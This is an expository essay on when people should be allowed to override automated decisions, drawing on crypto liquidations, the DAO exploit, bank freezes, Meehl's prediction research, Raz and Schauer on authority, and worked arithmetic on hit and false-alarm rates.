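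Forced sales become a problem when many lenders sell at once. For example, three groups of borrowers might have thresholds of $94,700, $93,800 and $92,900, and selling each group's bitcoin might lower the price by $1,000.

| Event | Price afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Bad news | $94,700 |
| Software sells the first group's bitcoin | $93,700 |
| Software sells the second group's bitcoin | $92,700 |
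| Software sells the third group's bitcoin | $91,700 |

The news alone lowered the price by 5.3%, enough to affect only the first group. The forced sales increased the fall to 8.3% and wiped out most of the other two groups' money as well.

An override for one borrower could make sense. She may have sent another $5,000 that will arrive in an hour, which the lender doesn't know. But other borrowers would say the same, and the lender could not check all their claims while the price was falling. A lender that waited alone would also do little to stop the fall, and would sell at a lower price than its competitors.

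Human lenders have the same problem. In March 2021 several banks that had financed the investment firm Archegos discussed winding down its positions gradually but reached no agreement. Some banks sold quickly and lost little, while Credit Suisse was slower and lost about $5.5 billion. Giving each lender discretion would therefore not have been enough, because the lenders needed a way to stop together. American stock exchanges have such a mechanism, which suspends all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% in a day.

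### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Crypto markets trade day and night and have no automatic halts of this kind, as FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) points out. On 10 October 2025, a threat of 100% American tariffs on China set off a worldwide fall in prices. Exchanges then closed more than $19 billion of leveraged crypto positions in about a day. Ved's *The Great De-Leveraging* calls it the largest day of liquidations in crypto's history.

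CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations* reports that Bitcoin fell 14.5%, from $122,574 to $104,783. The borrower in the example above would have lost the position before the price had fallen half that far. Smaller coins fell much further. On the exchange Binance, ATOM briefly went from $4 to a tenth of a cent, probably because almost no buyers were left when automatic sell orders arrived. Tariffs on China can hardly explain a fall of more than 99.9% in one coin on one exchange.

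SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a law firm's commentary, reports that at least 1.6 million leveraged accounts were liquidated. It describes about $19.3 billion as value destroyed, but liquidation totals normally count the full size of the positions that exchanges close. In the bitcoin example, the position was worth $94,700 when the software sold it, and the borrower had lost $5,300. Traders therefore probably lost much less than $19 billion on the positions, although people who held crypto without borrowing also lost money as prices fell.

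The data firm Amberdata gives a lower total of $9.89 billion over 14 hours, of which $6.93 billion came within 40 minutes. The two totals may differ because they cover different exchanges and time periods. Either way, a borrower who was asleep or on a flight could have lost everything before seeing a warning.

It is harder to say how much of the fall the forced sales caused. The tariff news would have lowered prices anyway, and SKrypto notes that people still dispute the main cause, with explanations ranging from excessive borrowing to a deliberate attack. But the speed of the fall and the brief collapse of smaller coins suggest that forced selling made it considerably worse.

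### Contracts that carry themselves out

Managers at a lender with automatic liquidation could still switch it off, but some contracts on a blockchain have nobody who can do that. A blockchain is a ledger copied on thousands of computers, and a self-executing or "smart" contract is a program stored on it. When someone sends the program money or an instruction, all the computers run the same code and record the same result. If someone changes the result on one computer, the others reject that version.

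The lack of an override is deliberate. If two strangers bet $1,000 through such a program, neither has to trust the other or a middleman to pay out. An administrator who could correct mistakes could also steal the money, take a bribe or lose the password. Designers can give someone the power to pause or change a program, and many now do, but users then have to trust that person or company. For example, the companies behind the largest dollar-linked coins can freeze coins held at a particular address.

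The best-known test of this idea was the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. It had no managers, and its investors were to vote on how to spend the money. In the spring of 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $150 million. Its terms gave the code priority over any plain-language description of it.

The code contained a mistake in the order of its steps. In simplified form, an investor's withdrawal worked like this:

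1. The program checked the investor's balance, say 100 ether.
2. It sent the investor 100 ether.
3. It set the balance to zero.

On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund run by code on the Ethereum blockchain. The attacker's program responded to each payment by immediately requesting another withdrawal. Each request arrived before the DAO had reduced the attacker's recorded balance, so the DAO paid again. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether this way, worth more than $50 million. No official could block the payments, which followed the DAO's code exactly.

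The DAO's rules kept the stolen ether locked in an offshoot of the fund for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers used that time to write new software for the whole network, which moved the DAO's ether, including the stolen part, into a program from which investors could reclaim their money. Most of the network adopted the software on 20 July 2016. In an earlier vote, weighted by ether held, a large majority favoured the change, but the holders of most ether did not vote.

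A minority refused on principle, arguing that if people can rewrite a ledger after a theft, they can also rewrite it for worse reasons, such as pressure from a government. They kept running the old software, and on their ledger the theft was never reversed. Since then there have been two currencies, Ethereum and Ethereum Classic, and anyone who owned ether before the split owned coins on both.

By the earlier definitions, the rescue was closer to a review than an override, since the theft had already taken effect. Very few victims could hope for such a remedy. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that many digital wallets depended on, which locked up more than 500,000 ether. The owners asked for a similar rescue, but the community did not agree to one, and the money stayed locked. Someone who sends $500 to the wrong address has practically no chance of persuading the network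 to change its ledger.

### Frozen and closed bank accounts

A bank can reverse an entry in its own ledger, but branch staff may be unable to help a customer whose account it has frozen. Banks use software to look for signs of fraud, money laundering and sanctions breaches. Common triggers are a name that resembles one on a sanctions list, a large payment that doesn't fit the customer's history, and money that arrives from many people and leaves within hours. Depending on the bank and the type of alert, the software either restricts the account at once or sends the case to an analyst.

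Suppose a café owner sells a van for £9,000, and the payment triggers a freeze on the owner's account two days before wages are due. A branch employee can see from the sale contract that the payment is legitimate, and can pass the contract on, but usually cannot lift the freeze. A specialist team that customers cannot call controls it.

The law can also prevent staff from explaining the freeze. A British bank that suspects money is criminal risks committing an offence if it lets the money move. It can report its suspicion to the National Crime Agency and ask for consent to go ahead. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal blocks the payment for another 31 days, which a court can extend. Telling the customer about the report can be a crime, because a money launderer could use the warning to hide evidence. A customer who hears "I can't tell you why" therefore cannot know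 whether the law forbids the employee to explain or the employee has no access to the reason.

Even accurate software will flag many innocent people, because few customers launder money. Suppose a bank has 100,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to launderers, and its software flags 90 of those and only 1% of the rest. It would flag 999 innocent customers' accounts, about 92% of all the accounts it flags. Freezing every flagged account until someone has checked it would catch most of the launderers, but it would also leave about 11 innocent customers without their money for each launderer caught.

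British banks and other businesses filed about 870,000 reports of suspicious activity in the year to March 2024. FCA figures show just over 343,000 account closures in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 in 2016–17. In February 2024 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published figures showing that eight large banks had closed more than 140,000 business accounts in a year, or 2.7% of the total. None of these figures measures how often software made the decision or how often it was wrong. Banks also close accounts because a business has stopped trading or has not answered requests for documents.

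The British government has since tightened the rules on account closures. For contracts made from 28 April 2026, banks must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific reason. The exceptions include suspected financial crime, so the new rules will not help the café owner. A branch employee could still help without knowing why the account is frozen. The bank would have to let staff send evidence directly to the team that can unfreeze the account, and require an answer before the wages are due.

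## The argument for allowing no exceptions

If branch staff could lift freezes, the café owner could pay wages on time. But a money launderer may also turn up with a contract for the sale of a van, and an employee who looks at it for two minutes may not be able to tell that it is fake. The best case for binding decisions starts from this worry. It has four steps:

1. On average, following the rule gives results at least as good as those of the people who would depart from it.
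2. Those people cannot reliably tell which cases are exceptions.
3. Letting them depart from the rule therefore makes the overall result worse.
4. So the organisation should forbid departures.

### Formulas usually predict as well as experts, or better

Most of the evidence that rules do at least as well as people comes from psychology. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines them. He found about 20 studies that had used both methods to predict such things as whether a patient would recover, and the formula did at least as well in every one.

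In one of these studies, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the grades of first-year students. They had interviewed the students and seen a range of test results, but they did no better than a formula that used only a student's rank at school and score on an aptitude test.

Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl wrote that later studies had "tended overwhelmingly" to come out the same way. The main meta-analysis, by William Grove and colleagues (2000), pooled 136 comparisons from psychology and medicine, on subjects ranging from IQ to heart disease. Collins (2018), in *People should use their judgment … except they’re often lousy at it*, quotes a summary of the results:

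| Result | Share of studies |
| --- | --- |
| Formula clearly more accurate | 46% |
| No significant difference | 48% |
| Experts clearly more accurate | 6% |

Some of the ties may only mean that a study was too small to detect a difference. Still, a tie is enough for the argument, which requires only that the rule do no worse than people.

Formulas have the advantage of consistency, whereas an expert may weigh the same facts differently on different days. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg found in 1970 that a formula modeled on how a clinician weighed test scores usually predicted better than the clinician did.

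This is strong evidence about prediction, but weaker evidence for banning overrides. Bishop and Trout, who call the finding the "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling" in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, limit it to cases where the formula and the expert use the same evidence. The housing caseworker with the son's lease has evidence that the software lacks. Grove's team found few studies in which experts did better, and in almost all of them the experts had more data than the formula. But experts with extra data don't always predict better, as the Minnesota counsellors showed.

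The evidence also concerns formulas that researchers had compared with real outcomes. Nobody trialled the final version of Australia's aged care algorithm before its rollout, so Meehl's findings are weak evidence that it is accurate. Universal credit's formula doesn't predict anything. The dispute in the Johnson case was about which month a payment should count towards, and data on outcomes could not have settled it.

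People who are worse than a rule on average may still improve on it by overriding it in a few cases. Suppose software gets 80 of 100 applications right, and an assessor working alone would get 70 right. The assessor follows the software except in five cases, and is right in four of them. The total rises from 80 to 83, because the assessor corrects four mistakes and adds one. The argument therefore depends mostly on its second step, that people cannot tell which cases are exceptions.

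### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to that step. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, subject and introversion score to estimate a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would set the formula aside. It leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that the researcher who built it found none in 750 cases.

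The term "broken-leg case" comes from this example and means a case in which a rare, decisive fact outside the model makes its prediction plainly wrong. Adding broken legs to the formula would help only a little, because there are too many other rare facts to list. The lease in the housing case is one of them. Anyone can read it, and everyone agrees on what it means for the deduction. By contrast, people could disagree about whether the professor has seemed tired lately and how much that matters.

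Meehl argued in his 1957 essay *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* that people should override a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

People think they have found a valid exception far more often than they have. Almost every file contains something unusual, such as a recent divorce or a very confident manner at interview, and it is easy to imagine a reason why that detail should change the decision. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed the research in the journal *Science* in 1989 and concluded that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula made more wrong changes than right ones.

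The sociologist Chris Snijders found much the same among purchasing managers. Snijders built a model from 5,200 purchases of computer equipment by Dutch companies, then used it to predict whether other purchases would arrive on time, stay within budget and satisfy the buyer. According to Collins, the model predicted better than the managers, and experienced managers did no better than beginners. Snijders also reports that experts usually improve when they can see a model's prediction but still do worse than the model alone. If so, their departures from the model's predictions must, on balance, reduce accuracy.

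However, some departures rest on real information. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied more than 22,000 bail cases in Harris County, Texas. They looked for simple rules that predicted each of 21 magistrates' decisions well, then picked out the decisions that none of these rules could explain. These made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. The researchers read the records for a sample of them, and every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but that was missing from the database.

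The magistrates therefore had private information in at least some of these cases. The study did not test whether they used it well, which would require knowing what happened to the defendants afterwards. Other researchers have tested this in courts, hospitals and shops, and the answer may well differ between workplaces.

### From harmful departures to a ban

To justify banning all departures from automated decisions, defenders of a ban have to show both that staff do more harm than good when they can depart freely, and that no workable limit would keep the good departures and exclude most of the bad ones. An organisation could, for example, allow departures only when a document proves the exceptional fact, or only when a second person agrees. European trading firms must get a second person's agreement before they override a hard block.

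Supporters of a no-exceptions rule can reply that limits on exceptions weaken over time. Staff learn which phrases get a request approved, and a supervisor who has never met the applicant has little basis for refusing. Once one family has received an exception, the next will ask for the same. These problems are serious when an exception rests on an impression, such as an assessor's sense that a man is frailer than his score, but much less so when it rests on something a second person can check, such as a lease or a diagnosis of motor neurone disease.

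### Raz on authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made a similar but more general argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz was writing about governments and other institutions, so in a benefits office the authority would be the agency that adopts the software, and the caseworker would be subject to it.

Raz's central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the second would do better by following the first's directives than by judging alone. Doing better means doing better at what the second person already has reason to do. For example, a caseworker already has reason to pay people what they are entitled to, so the agency has authority if its directives help the caseworker do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that Raz also held that a directive replaces the reasons it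 is based on, so the caseworker should not weigh it alongside those reasons.

Raz defended allowing no exceptions by imagining someone who tries to compromise. Suppose the agency is right in 80% of cases and the caseworker in 70%, and the caseworker knows nothing that the agency doesn't. The caseworker gives the agency's answer extra weight but departs from it when they feel strongly enough. They do as well as the agency in the cases where they follow it, but keep making mistakes at their own, higher rate in the rest. They can match the agency's record only by giving up their own judgement completely.

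This argument holds only if the caseworker has no private information and is no more reliable when they feel strongly. If caseworkers usually feel strongly because they have seen a lease, the compromise may work better than always obeying.

Critics have also argued that it is irrational to ignore the facts of a case. If a rule should sometimes give way, people have to know when, and finding out seems to require the same weighing of reasons that the rule was meant to replace. Raz replied that people should look only for clear mistakes. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which includes a fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see the mistake, although it may be tiny. An answer that is wrong by thousands may look fine until somebody repeats the sum.

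The clear mistakes Raz describes are similar to Meehl's broken-leg cases. A caseworker could correct the deduction for a son who has moved out, but could not reopen a case because £70 seems like a lot. This is a good reason to stop staff from reweighing every case, but a poor reason to stop them from correcting plain errors.

*Second-Order Reasons* (1989), an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, argues that people in institutions often rely on reasons that, unlike Raz's, do not shut out the underlying considerations. For instance, a caseworker might follow the software unless they are very sure it is wrong. The article adds that reasoning this way requires some familiarity with the values behind a decision, so the caseworker would have to know what the deduction is for.

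Raz's account also justifies authority separately for each person. An assessor with 20 years' experience may do better without the tool. If so, the tool has no authority over them, though it may have authority over a colleague who started last month. An agency could hardly run on that basis, because most assessors would consider themselves experienced.

### Schauer on rules

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why a rule can be worth following even when it gives the wrong answer. In one of his examples, a restaurant bans dogs because they annoy the customers. The ban keeps out a dog that would annoy nobody and lets in a screaming toddler. If the waiter can ignore the ban whenever a dog seems harmless, the waiter is applying a different rule, "keep out annoying things", and might as well not have the ban. Schauer argues that a rule has force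 only if people follow it in some cases where it serves its purpose badly.

A restaurant that bans dogs makes a mistake when it turns away a quiet one. If waiters judge each dog instead, they will also make mistakes, and those may be worse in total. A restaurant with waiters who always judged correctly would do better without the ban, but most restaurants don't have such waiters.

Schauer saw that this puts managers and staff in conflict even when both are reasonable. The manager has good reason to enforce the ban every time, because waiters misjudge dogs, but a waiter who can see that a particular dog is asleep has good reason to let it in. The Ontario caseworkers who adjusted their answers to get the result they wanted were in the waiter's position. An agency that wants no exceptions therefore cannot rely on explaining why the rule is good for the agency as a whole, and will also need hard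 blocks or penalties. Schauer did accept, though, that a strong enough reason could justify breaking a rule.

### Equal treatment and its limits

Besides accuracy, another reason to prefer a binding rule is that people in the same position should get the same result, which officials with discretion often fail to provide. In the Texas bail study, magistrates decided whether to release people without payment or require cash bail. Manchanda and colleagues found that rulings in two similar cases matched 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. Two of the magistrates differed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger.

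Facts missing from the database can't easily explain the gap, because they would also reduce agreement among a single magistrate's own rulings. Whether a defendant went free seems to have depended partly on which magistrate was on duty.

A binding rule would remove that kind of luck, but the people it treats alike may match only on the facts it uses. Two Australians with the same scores get the same care budget, even if one of them depends on a wife who is about to have surgery. Schauer thought that fairness was a weaker argument for rules than people usually suppose, because rules force officials to treat unlike cases alike. Rules can also treat people differently when they are alike in every way that matters. Danielle Johnson was £183.96 worse off than someone on the same wages whose payday fell in the middle of the month. Differences between officials can also still affect the result,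 through the answers they enter before the rule applies.

### Pressure, predictability and budgets

Some shops display a notice that staff cannot open the safe. This protects the staff, because threatening them would be pointless. A benefits officer who cannot raise an award is similarly hard to bribe or bully. The officer also cannot favour a relative, or act on prejudice in the way the Dutch grant officers did when they gave women less.

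But people can still put pressure on whoever writes the rule. If software sets the budget, a care company gains little by charming one assessor, but it could gain a lot by persuading the ministry to change a weight in the formula. Fewer people need watching in a ministry than in a network of assessment offices, but each of them affects far more money. Well-organised groups are also more likely to get the rule changed than one person with an unusual problem.

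Rules also help people plan, because people know in advance what a rule requires. Legal scholars contrast a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, with a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so they suit situations that come up often.

That benefit depends on people being able to work out the result. A universal credit claimant can calculate 55% of their earnings above the allowance to find how much their payment will fall (the rate was 63% until late 2021). For most of its first year, Australia's aged care tool made binding decisions that the people who depended on it could not predict.

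Governments also use binding rules to control spending. If Australian assessors could raise care levels and moved 5% of 250,000 people from level 3 to level 4, at A$7,731 per person per year, spending would rise by about A$97 million a year. A finance ministry has good reason to worry about thousands of small decisions it cannot forecast. But it could also limit the cost by giving each region a fixed sum to spend on overrides, instead of banning them. A ban may save less than it appears to, because some people who get too little help at home will end up in hospital.

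### Errors at scale, and the claim to be heard

When officials decide separately, their mistakes usually differ. Suppose 50 nurses each misjudge 10% of their patients, more or less at random, and a formula misjudges only 8%. If that 8% includes nearly everyone with cerebral palsy, those patients will get the wrong number of hours of care every year, whichever nurse visits them. The average error rate doesn't show this, and neither would a meta-analysis that compared only averages. However, a programmer can correct a shared mistake for everyone at once, while retraining 50 nurses takes months. Somebody has to find the mistake first, and the designer of the Arkansas formula did so only after a lawsuit.

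People may also object to a binding decision without claiming that it is wrong. Someone about to lose their income can reasonably want another person to hear about their circumstances and respond, even if the decision stays the same. Manchanda and colleagues found that most of the magistrates' decisions followed simple rules, but still argue that defendants always need access to a human decision-maker, because the data may be wrong or the circumstances unusual.

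Raz's theory leaves some room for this objection. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) set a second condition for legitimate authority, that acting on the right reasons must matter more than deciding for oneself. This condition protects a person's choice of friends, for example, even if psychologists could choose better ones. It helps benefit claimants less, because they never decide their own awards. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If so, an agency needs to show more than good results to defend a binding rule.

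A defender of the rule could reply that citizens had their say when parliament passed the law. But parliament did not consider the man whose wife is about to have surgery, and would not have had time to. His assessor can listen but cannot change his budget. Being heard matters much more when the listener can act or can reach someone who can. A reviewer, rather than the assessor, could have the power to change the budget, though the man would then have to wait for help.

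Raz's case for obedience also holds only while people do better by obeying, so somebody has to keep checking that they do. A ban on exceptions can make checking harder, because the agency may have no record of how often staff think the software is wrong.

An agency can collect that information without letting anyone override decisions, by asking staff to record their disagreements and examining a sample of the cases. It also has to act on what it learns. Colleen Taylor warned senior officials about Robodebt in 2017, but the government did not concede that the debts were unlawful until November 2019.

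## When an override improves the result: the arithmetic

Staff who depart from automated decisions correct some mistakes and make others. When the decision is a yes or a no, three numbers determine whether they do more good than harm:

- ***e*, the error rate:** the share of automated decisions that are wrong.
- ***h*, the hit rate:** the share of wrong decisions that the person overrides.
- ***f*, the false-alarm rate:** the share of right decisions that the person overrides.

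Overriding a wrong yes-or-no decision makes it right, and overriding a right one makes it wrong. The person therefore corrects a share *e* × *h* of all cases and spoils a share (1 − *e*) × *f*:

change in accuracy = *e* × *h* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

Overriding helps if this is above zero. Moving the second term across and dividing by *e* × *f* gives the condition:

*h* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

The left side measures how well the person tells wrong decisions from correct ones. The right side is the number of correct decisions for each wrong one.

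Suppose software grants or refuses 10,000 applications for a benefit, and the caseworkers who check its decisions override 40% of the wrong ones (*h*) and 5% of the right ones (*f*). The ratio of *h* to *f* is 8.

| Error rate | Corrected | Spoiled | Net change | Ratio needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 800 | 400 | +400 | 4 |
| 10% | 400 | 450 | −50 | 9 |
| 2% | 80 | 490 | −410 | 49 |

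The caseworkers are equally good at spotting mistakes in all three rows. At a 2% error rate, they have only 200 mistakes to find and 9,800 right decisions they could spoil. Their overrides fix as many decisions as they spoil when the software is wrong in about 11% of cases.

### More than half of the overrides must be right

Put more simply, overriding improves accuracy only when more than half of the overrides are right. At a 10% error rate, the caseworkers make 850 overrides and 400 of them are right, or 47%. The share is 67% at a 20% error rate and 14% at a 2% error rate.

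*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a version of this for people who form their own view before they see the machine's. If the machine is more accurate than the person, and the person overrides it only when they disagree, the pair does better than either alone exactly when more than half of the overrides are right.

They also counted the outcomes in seven clinical studies, and *h* and *f* follow from their counts. Here are two of the seven:

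| | Bowel lesions | Knee scans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate of the AI | 27% | 20% |
| Hit rate | 42% | 66% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.5% | 20% |
| Ratio achieved | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Ratio needed | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Change from the AI's accuracy | +7.3 points | −3.0 points |

The radiologists reading knee scans caught a much larger share of the AI's errors than the bowel specialists did, but they made the results worse because they also rejected a fifth of its correct answers. The AI in the knee study was simulated, so the comparison is weak evidence about real knee software, but the same arithmetic applies.

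Overriding wrong decisions more often than right ones therefore does not always improve the result. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff who screen reports of child abuse overrode decisions in this way. Their *h* was larger than their *f*, which guarantees an improvement only if the system is wrong at least half the time.

Overriding correct judgments can do a lot of damage when a system is accurate. In a lie-detection experiment, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw predictions from a model that was 90% accurate scored only 76%. To score that low, they must have rejected about 15% of its correct judgments, or more if they caught any of its mistakes.

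### What happens as the system improves

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, made a similar argument about psychological tests. A test is useful only if it produces more correct decisions than relying on how common the condition is. If 2% of patients have a condition, a clinician who says "no" every time is right 98% of the time, and a fairly good test can easily do worse. Similarly, a caseworker who looks for rare software errors can be right less often than one who accepts every automated decision.

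The table above assumes that *h* and *f* stay the same as the software improves, and they probably don't. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people to look for a T among similar shapes, with help from a simulated model whose accuracy ranged from 50% to 95%. People noticed fewer of the model's errors when it was very accurate.

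People also miss rare things when no software is helping them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and harmless. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because most students tended to make the same mistake.

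But the students also raised fewer false alarms when cancerous cells were rare. If caseworkers respond in the same way, a lower hit rate need not make their overrides worse. The effect depends on whether the ratio of *h* to *f* rises as fast as the condition requires.

Suppose the caseworkers start overriding only when they have a document that settles the matter, such as the son's lease. They now catch 10% of the wrong decisions but reject only 0.1% of the right ones, so their ratio is 100. At a 2% error rate, they correct 20 decisions and spoil about 10. They catch a quarter as many mistakes as before, but the net loss of 410 becomes a net gain of about 10. This arithmetic is behind Meehl's advice to override a formula very seldom, and only in cases as clear as a broken leg.

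The ratio's upper limit depends on what people know that the system doesn't. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who shares some evidence with an AI but treats its advice as independent. For example, a caseworker might see that an applicant has missed two appointments and that the software rates the application as doubtful, and count these as two reasons for refusal, although the software based its rating on the same appointments. In their model, if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, leaving the decision to the AI eventually gives the best results.

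There may also be little to gain from overriding. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the AI alone was right on 68.9% of the questions. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so choosing between the two answers could have added at most 8.9 points. Choosing based on each side's confidence added 0.4 points, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

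### When errors rise, or cluster in one group

Overrides that do harm now may help later if the software becomes less accurate. Suppose the benefit software is wrong in 5% of cases, and caseworkers who could override it would correct 200 decisions and spoil 475. The agency sensibly bans overrides. Then the law changes, and for three months nobody updates the software, which is now wrong in 20% of cases. The same caseworkers would now correct 800 decisions for every 400 they spoiled, but the ban is still in force.

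The agency may not know that the error rate has risen. But if it asks staff to record their disagreements, it will see the number rise from 675 to 1,200 per 10,000 cases, which is a good reason to check for more errors.

Even when the overall error rate is steady, it can hide a group of cases in which overriding pays. Suppose the software's 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases are spread like this:

| | Ordinary cases | Unusual cases |
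| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of cases | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 540 (6%) | 460 (46%) |
| Corrected | 216 | 184 |
| Spoiled | 423 | 27 |
| Net change | −207 | +157 |

Together these give the net loss of 50 calculated earlier. If the agency allowed overrides only in the unusual cases, it would gain 157 right decisions, even with caseworkers no better at their job. It would have to identify those cases beforehand, perhaps by a feature such as a birth abroad.

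In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) improved accuracy by replacing some of an AI's answers with those of human raters. The AI checked facts in 1,918 sentences and was right 87.7% of the time, against 80.6% for a majority vote of the raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Using the raters' answers for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The method worked because this AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, which was not true of the model that Xu and colleagues used.

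Software can also use past cases to learn when people need its help. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) examined an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would break their bail terms. People's first guesses were more accurate than the algorithm's 36% of the time. Noti and Chen trained a second model to show the algorithm's prediction only when it was likely to improve on the person's. People who got advice this way made better predictions than people who always saw the algorithm's.

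### When one mistake is worse than the other

The arithmetic so far has counted every mistake the same. But wrongly refusing care to someone who can't wash or dress alone is usually worse than wrongly granting it to someone who could have managed without it.

This example again uses the 10% error rate, but counts a wrongful refusal as five units of harm and a wrongful grant as one. Whether overriding improves the result now depends on how many of the errors are refusals and how many are grants. In the example, the software refuses care to 5,000 people and grants it to another 5,000, and *h* and *f* are the same for both groups. The table shows the harm that overriding prevents (+) or causes (−) under two splits of the 1,000 errors.

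| What the overrides do | 500 wrongful refusals, 500 wrongful grants | 800 wrongful refusals, 200 wrongful grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse wrongful refusals | 200 × 5 = +1,000 | 320 × 5 = +1,600 |
| Reverse wrongful grants | 200 × 1 = +200 | 80 × 1 = +80 |
| Grant care that was rightly refused | 225 × 1 = −225 | 210 × 1 = −210 |
| Refuse care that was rightly granted | 225 × 5 = −1,125 | 240 × 5 = −1,200 |
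| **Net** | **−150** | **+270** |

When the software's errors are split evenly between wrongful refusals and less serious mistakes, giving the refusals extra weight doesn't make overriding improve the result, because caseworkers both prevent and make serious mistakes in the same proportion as minor ones. Overriding does improve the result when most of the software's errors are wrongful refusals.

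An agency could instead allow overrides in one direction only, from refusal to grant. That removes the second and fourth rows, and the net benefit becomes 775 units with the even split and 1,390 with the uneven one. With the even split, the one-way override still makes decisions slightly less accurate, since it corrects 200 and spoils 225. It is still worth having because correcting a wrongful refusal counts for more than wrongly granting care. It also adds 425 people to the care budget, more than half of whom don't qualify.

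For a one-way override, the condition becomes:

*h* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / (*w* × *e*)

Here *e* is the error rate among refusals only, and *w* is how many wrongful grants are as bad as one wrongful refusal. At a 10% error rate, raising *w* from 1 to 5 lowers the ratio needed from 9 to 1.8. At a 2% error rate with the same *w*, the ratio needed is 9.8, so caseworkers with a ratio of 8 would still do more harm than good.

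A caseworker can apply the same weights to a single file. Granting care prevents five units of harm if the person qualifies and causes one if they don't, so the caseworker should grant it whenever the chance that they qualify is above one in six. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a similar formula, where the gain from changing a decision depends on how far the probability is above or below a threshold that reflects the harm from each kind of error.

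### Wrong replacements and the cost of checking

Australia's aged care tool chooses among eight levels, so an assessor can be right that level 3 is wrong and still replace it with another wrong level. If *s* is the share of justified overrides that end in the right answer, the change in accuracy is:

*e* × *h* × *s* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

At a 20% error rate, the caseworkers in the earlier example override 800 wrong decisions and replace 400 right ones with wrong ones. If they choose the right replacement for three-quarters of the wrong decisions, their net gain falls from 400 to 200. If they choose it for half, the gain disappears. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, participants who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time. At that rate, the caseworkers would have a net loss of about 169. This calculation treats a near miss as a complete failure, which is too harsh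 when someone who needs level 6 is moved from level 3 to level 5.

Finding errors and fixing them are equally important because the formula multiplies the two rates. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of American food benefits in which staff checked the payments that an AI flagged. Lowering either the AI's detection rate or the reviewers' success at correcting flagged errors from 80% to 60% left 17 jurisdictions able to reach their target for payment errors.

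Checking also takes time. If each of the 10,000 checks takes six minutes, the agency spends 1,000 hours, which costs £30,000 at £30 an hour. At a 20% error rate, the agency pays £75 for each additional right decision, which is cheap if the typical mistake costs a tenant £70 every month. At a 12% error rate, the caseworkers correct 480 decisions and spoil 440, so each of the 40 additional right decisions costs £750.

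As the AI becomes more accurate, it also becomes harder to pay people to check carefully. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider workers who earn a bonus for each correct result. If the AI is wrong once in 10 cases, a careful worker can earn an extra bonus on at most one case in 10. If it is wrong once in 1,000, the bonus must be about 100 times as large to make the same effort worthwhile. They propose planting some errors and paying workers for finding them. Their model gives accuracy as 1 − *p*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the AI's error rate and *q* is the share of its errors that the worker catches. In this model, workers never mistake a correct result for an error, so checking can't make the results worse. That is too optimistic for most of the systems described here.

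### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each case separately, but an override can affect later cases too. Suppose the caseworkers' overrides lose 50 right decisions a year, but their written reasons reveal a coding error, like the one in Arkansas, that causes 300 mistakes a year. Correcting it would prevent enough mistakes in one year to make up for six years of losses. A record of disagreements could reveal the same error without overrides, though staff may take less care over a form that doesn't change the decision.

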